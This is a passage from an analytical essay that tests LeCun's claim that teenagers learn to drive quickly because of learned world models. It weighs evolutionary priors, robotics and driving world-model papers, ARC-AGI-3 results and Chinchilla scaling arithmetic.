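These compression ratios are far from 170,000, so the experiment shows that the mechanism is possible but not whether it could work for a cortex. A second result matters more for driving. The inherited wiring gave the photograph network a better starting point but did not make it learn any faster from there. Wiring evolved for digits slightly slowed learning to recognize clothes. But when the researchers moved only the first two layers from the photograph task to reading house numbers, the inherited version did help. Unlike specialized knowledge,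 general visual machinery seems to carry over to new tasks.

Another reply is that evolution supplied ways of learning instead of facts. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, has argued on Patel's podcast that the most important thing evolution produced was the brain's loss functions, the measures of error or success that guide learning. Patel finds this more plausible than inherited parameters. Hunger, pain and curiosity could all serve as loss functions, and they need far less space in the genome than a wiring diagram.

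Some support comes from machines. Knoche cites Agent57, a program that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a test set, including some that earlier programs had failed at. It still needed an enormous amount of play, so curiosity may do more to explain which problems a learner can solve than how quickly it solves them.

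Sutskever told Patel there is "a pretty strong case" that evolution has given people a lot that helps with vision, hearing and locomotion. He suggested that good vision might explain much of LeCun's driving example, though he remembered the figure as 10 hours. He thinks evolution is unlikely to explain human ability in mathematics and coding, because both are too recent. People learn those well too, which he takes as a sign that they may simply have better learning methods.

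Driving falls between these two groups. Cars have existed for about 140 years, far too short a time for natural selection to produce an instinct for driving. But drivers judge distances, track moving objects and steer around obstacles, as their ancestors did for millions of years. Sutskever's argument from mathematics therefore doesn't transfer easily to driving, because a quick learner may be relying on abilities that evolved long before cars.

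An inherited fear of falling would help the driver in LeCun's cliff story, but the evidence that people inherit one is mixed. Dubey and colleagues cite research in which infants could tell a walkable step from a cliff only at about 18 months, well after most have begun to crawl. This doesn't prove that infants learn the distinction, since inherited traits such as teeth can also take time to develop. Still, experience of moving around probably contributes a lot.

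The driver in the cliff story must also prefer not to fall. A world model predicts the fall but does not provide that preference. Sutskever uses a similar ability to explain how teenagers learn without constant feedback. He credits them with a robust value function, a running sense of how well things are going, so a learner knows she took a corner badly without waiting for a crash or a comment from her instructor. He suspects that evolution built part of this into human emotions. LeCun's wider account allows for such preferences, since he says drives direct animal behaviour and includes a separate "intrinsic cost" in his proposed architecture. P4 omits them because it identifies the teenager's knowledge with a world model.

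P4 holds in a weaker form. Much of what the teenager brings to her first lesson is probably a world model she built during her own life, since the genome is too small to contain a detailed model of the world and children evidently learn a great deal about objects and roads. She built it by acting as well as watching, with inherited visual machinery and drives. She also brings social knowledge and a sense of what counts as driving badly. If that is right, a machine that watched 64,000 hours of video might still take longer than she does to learn to drive, unless its designers found substitutes for what she inherited.

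## Whether the gap shows that current AI lacks world models

P5 is the claim that current methods do not learn the kind of world model that lets a teenager drive after 20 hours. Comparing hours of practice can't test this, because the teenager and the machine start with different knowledge. In his exchange with Knoche, Byrnes proposed a fairer comparison, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience (roaming virtual worlds, watching YouTube, reading books) and then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He says that no known algorithm would then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

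Byrnes does not cite anyone who has run this experiment, so he is inferring the result from nobody selling the product. That seems reasonable, given how much a cheaper way to develop self-driving cars would be worth. Knoche doubts that it would be cheaper, partly because the resulting network might not fit in a car's computer. But he concedes much of P5 by agreeing that researchers are "still missing a few algorithmic ideas", especially about training a world model whose knowledge transfers to new tasks.

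Knoche also gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied real driving. It would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current car computer. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is 27% of the teenager's waking life but nearly 900 times her 20 hours of practice. Byrnes asked whether general experience could stand in for driving, and all of these hours would be driving, so Byrnes would still have a point even if Knoche is right.

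EfficientZero V2 also shows that P5 is false if taken literally, because the program learns a world model of each game and plans with it. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games, though on Private Eye it scored 100 against a human's 70,000 or so. The version of P5 worth testing is that no current method learns a world model broad enough to make a new physical skill quick to learn.

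### What learned world models can do so far

The machine with the training schedule closest to a teenager's is a robot arm. In *V-JEPA 2*, a project that LeCun worked on, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict an abstract description of the missing parts. They then trained a second network on just under 62 hours of robot video to predict how each movement of the arm would change the scene. Nobody labelled the videos with the task or whether the robot had succeeded.

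A person gives the system a photograph of the desired result. It searches for movements whose predicted outcome looks most like the photograph, makes the first movement, and plans again. The researchers tried it in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, which had learned by imitation from a much larger collection of robot recordings.

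| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence for the mechanism in P4. The system learned mostly by watching, and then needed about as many hours of robot data as a British learner needs in a car. It also did much better than Cosmos, a video-generating model that took four minutes to choose each movement and never successfully picked up and placed an object. That supports LeCun's preference for predicting abstractions rather than pixels.

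The result is much weaker evidence that the method learns as efficiently as a person. A million hours is about 16 times the teenager's waking life, and even a small child, with far less experience, can move a cup. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also supplied photographs of the intermediate steps. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The system needed 16 seconds to choose each movement, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels more than 200 metres in that time.

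Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, took imagined practice further. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, without interacting with the real game during training. It first learned to predict the next video frames from the player's actions, then to imitate the players. Finally, it improved by practicing inside its own predictions, using reinforcement learning.

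In tests of up to an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found a diamond in about seven of 1,000 attempts. Experienced players take 20 minutes on average to find one. To help the program, the researchers gave it a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks to follow. Still, an earlier program trained to imitate players on about 100 times as much video rarely got beyond making sticks.

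Another of their experiments matters more for LeCun's argument than the diamonds do. The researchers used all the video but kept the record of key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours of it. The model still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as one trained with the full record. In another version, the action records came only from the game's ordinary landscape, and the model still predicted much of what actions would do in two strange-looking regions that appeared only in its unlabelled video. The model learned mostly by observation, as P4 describes, although all of the video came from the game it was tested on.

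The most relevant system for driving comes from *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper LeCun co-wrote. The system's world model learned from either 10 or 70 hours of driving video, amounts that a learner driver could match, but it also relied on an image network that other researchers had already trained. Without any training in choosing actions, the system predicts what the front camera would see at the end of each of 256 preset four-second paths, then picks the path whose prediction best matches a goal image.

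The goal image makes the task easier because it is the picture the camera recorded four seconds later. It shows where the human driver ended up, so the system only has to work out how to get there. The goals were 20 metres away on average, and the system missed them by an average of 4 metres. With 8,192 paths to choose from, it missed by 2.8 metres but took 18 seconds to plan. On a standard driving score out of 100, it got 67.3 with 256 paths and 72.9 with 8,192, while the best trained system in the same comparison got 91.7. It fell short partly because its planning includes nothing to make it avoid collisions. Seven times as much video raised the score surprisingly little, from 64.9 to 67.3.

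The lack of any safety goal is a general problem. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActWorld-JEPA* that predicting the future well does not establish which of several driving plans is best. They added a component, trained on planning examples, that adjusts the scores of the candidate plans. The driver in the cliff story likewise has to prefer some outcomes to others, as well as predict them.

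### Cars that already train in world models

Self-driving companies already use learned world models, which is the most direct evidence against a simple reading of P5. According to Knoche, Waymo has adapted Genie 3, a Google model that generates interactive scenes, to produce artificial camera and lidar readings. Waymo trains its driving software in this simulator, and Tesla trains its software in a simulator learned from customers' video. Both companies have still collected an enormous amount of real driving data.

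*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such training works at comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system. A network that only copies recorded drivers has trouble recovering from its own mistakes. If it drifts half a metre to the left, it sees a view that is rare in the recordings, so it has little to copy. The company therefore lets the network drive in generated video, where it can drift, and a second model shows it how to get back to where the human driver ended up. The network learned to keep its lane and change lanes without hand-written driving rules, and it now runs in real cars. The company trained the world model on up to 400,000 one-minute clips, or about 6,700 hours of video, more than 300 times LeCun's 20 hours.

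So the lack of a learned world model cannot be the whole reason these systems need so much data. LeCun could reply that the companies' models are trained on driving video, so they contain little of the general knowledge a teenager brings from the rest of her life. He could add that comma.ai uses its world model only for training. On the road, a separate network turns camera images into steering without first predicting the results of different actions. Practice in a simulator can teach such a network to avoid cliffs, but it may not help in a situation the simulator never produced.

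Both replies are plausible, but they make P5 harder to test because it now concerns how broad a system's world model is and when the system uses it. LeCun has not said how broad the model must be.

### Language models and unfamiliar games

LLMs pose a different problem for P5 because they sometimes learn very quickly. Knoche notes that a leading model can read the documentation for unfamiliar software once and then use it correctly. The model's parameters stay the same. The text in its input changes the network's internal activity, and the model loses what it learned when that text is gone.

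Lasting learning is much slower. Patel writes that AI companies use at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and that a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that an LLM must be trained for every situation it may encounter. That fits Patel's account of lasting learning, but a model can do more with new information in its input than LeCun's claim implies.

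The best test of this quick learning is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test, reports that people can solve all of the games, while leading AI systems scored under 1% in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, then a record, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

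These scores measure how efficiently a machine completes levels, not the percentage of games it solves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains that each completed level is scored by dividing the human's number of actions by the machine's and squaring the result. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The human number is roughly the median among people playing for the first time. Time spent reasoning does not affect the score.

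Squaring exaggerates the rise since March, because a system that solved levels inefficiently would have scored almost nothing. The organizers also made the human standard easier to match after launch. The standard was originally the second-best player, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, and is now the median player. If the second-best player used half as many actions as the median player, the change would only quadruple a score, so most of the improvement must be real.

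In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. When ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra keep its internal reasoning between moves, its best score rose to 99.9%. In one run with that setup, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This comparison counts only practice at the game and ignores what the model learned beforehand, just as P1 ignores the teenager's childhood. Counted this way, the model learns these games faster than a typical person.

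GPT-6 Astra also appears to do this by building world models. Its notes recorded where objects were, what rules they followed and which moves to make next. When the testers let it run code, it wrote a program to predict how guards would patrol a maze and checked the predictions against what happened. That matches LeCun's definition of a world model. GPT-6 Astra belongs to the family of systems that LeCun advises researchers to abandon, though he might object that it is no longer a pure LLM.

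These results probably do not carry over to driving. The games pause while the player thinks, and their rules never vary, so a few lines of shorthand can describe them completely. A driver has about a second to guess what a cyclist on a wet road will do, and nobody can write down the rules for that. ARC Prize itself says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world. The results are strong evidence against the claim that systems built from LLMs cannot model an unfamiliar world, but they are much weaker evidence about whether such systems can model the physical world, where LeCun thinks text is inadequate.

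### Is the machine just too small?

Knoche offers a rival explanation for the gap, which is that the brain is much bigger than the networks people compare it with. He counts about 150 trillion synapses (connections between brain cells), while a rumoured figure for one of the largest LLMs is 10 trillion parameters. Treating a synapse as one parameter is a crude assumption. But larger networks do generally need less data to reach a given level of error, and a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law describes by how much:

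L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the model's average prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second term is the error due to limited model size, and the third is the error due to limited data. Researchers found A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

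Patel used this law to argue that size cannot explain the gap. He considered a compute-optimal model, one whose developers have divided a fixed computing budget between size and data in the best way. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N times D, and at the best division the size term is b/a times the data term. The two terms together therefore equal (1 + b/a) times the data term. If N becomes unlimited, the size term vanishes, and the data term can grow to fill the whole amount without making the model worse. The data needed then falls by a factor of

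(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is about 8.5, close to Patel's "factor of ~10". Even an unlimited model size would therefore reduce his estimated gap only from 1,000–10,000 times to roughly 100–1,000 times.

The calculation is correct, but a self-driving car is not a compute-optimal model. Its network has to fit in the car and respond quickly. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 GB of memory, which Knoche says is room for about 32 billion parameters at most. That is nearly 5,000 times fewer than the brain's synapses. Rearranging the formula shows what happens to a network that cannot grow:

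D = (B / (L − E − A/N^a))^(1/b)

As the target error L approaches E + A/N^a, the denominator approaches zero and the data needed grows without limit. No amount of data can bring the error below that level. How much data a larger model saves therefore depends on how much of the reducible error, L − E, comes from the network's small size.

| Share of reducible error due to size | Data saved with unlimited size |
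|---|---|
| 45% (compute-optimal) | 8.5 times |
| 75% | 140 times |
| 90% | 3,700 times |
| 99% | 14 million times |

Patel's whole gap would disappear if size accounted for between 86% and 92% of the car's reducible error. Nobody knows whether it does. The constants come from models that predict text, and they could be quite different for driving. Some other constants would change the nature of Patel's result, although he says they would not. If a and b were both 0.1, even a compute-optimal model could save a factor of about 1,000.

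Size may not explain everything, because the memory limit applies only to the network in the car. A company could train a huge driving network in a data centre and test in a simulator whether it learned from a few hundred hours. If it did, the huge network could then generate as much practice as the small one needed. Waymo and Tesla have the computers to try this, and would have a strong incentive to use it if it worked. Byrnes likewise rejects the idea that somebody could already build his general learner but hasn't because it would not fit in a car. He accepts that the size explanation is consistent, but thinks that brains differ from LLMs in too many other ways, including how they keep learning throughout life.

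### From P5 to the conclusion

Suppose P5 is true in its narrower form, and no current method learns a world model broad enough to make driving quick to learn. C is the claim that human-level AI needs methods that do. Byrnes's comparison gives C some support, but his imagined learner could fail for other reasons. It might have no good sense of what counts as driving badly, or be unable to retain what it learned from each lesson. Knoche's list of missing pieces includes continual learning, reward models and the replay of past experience, as well as world models. Byrnes himself thinks the missing piece is an undiscovered kind of reinforcement learning that plans with a world model, which is close to LeCun's view but not the same.

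C also doesn't specify how to build the world model. Dreamer 4 learns by generating video, which LeCun considers the wrong approach, and GPT-6 Astra writes its world models in symbols. Someone could accept C and keep working on LLMs, so LeCun's advice to avoid them needs a further argument.

A direct test would train two systems of the same size on the same data, one with a world model and one without, and compare how much driving practice each needed. In a small, similar experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained the same network twice to imitate human drivers, once with a component taken from their world model and once with that component starting from random settings. The world model's component raised the driving score from 80.2 to 85.4, a useful gain from learning to predict, but they did not measure whether it reduced the hours of driving the network needed.
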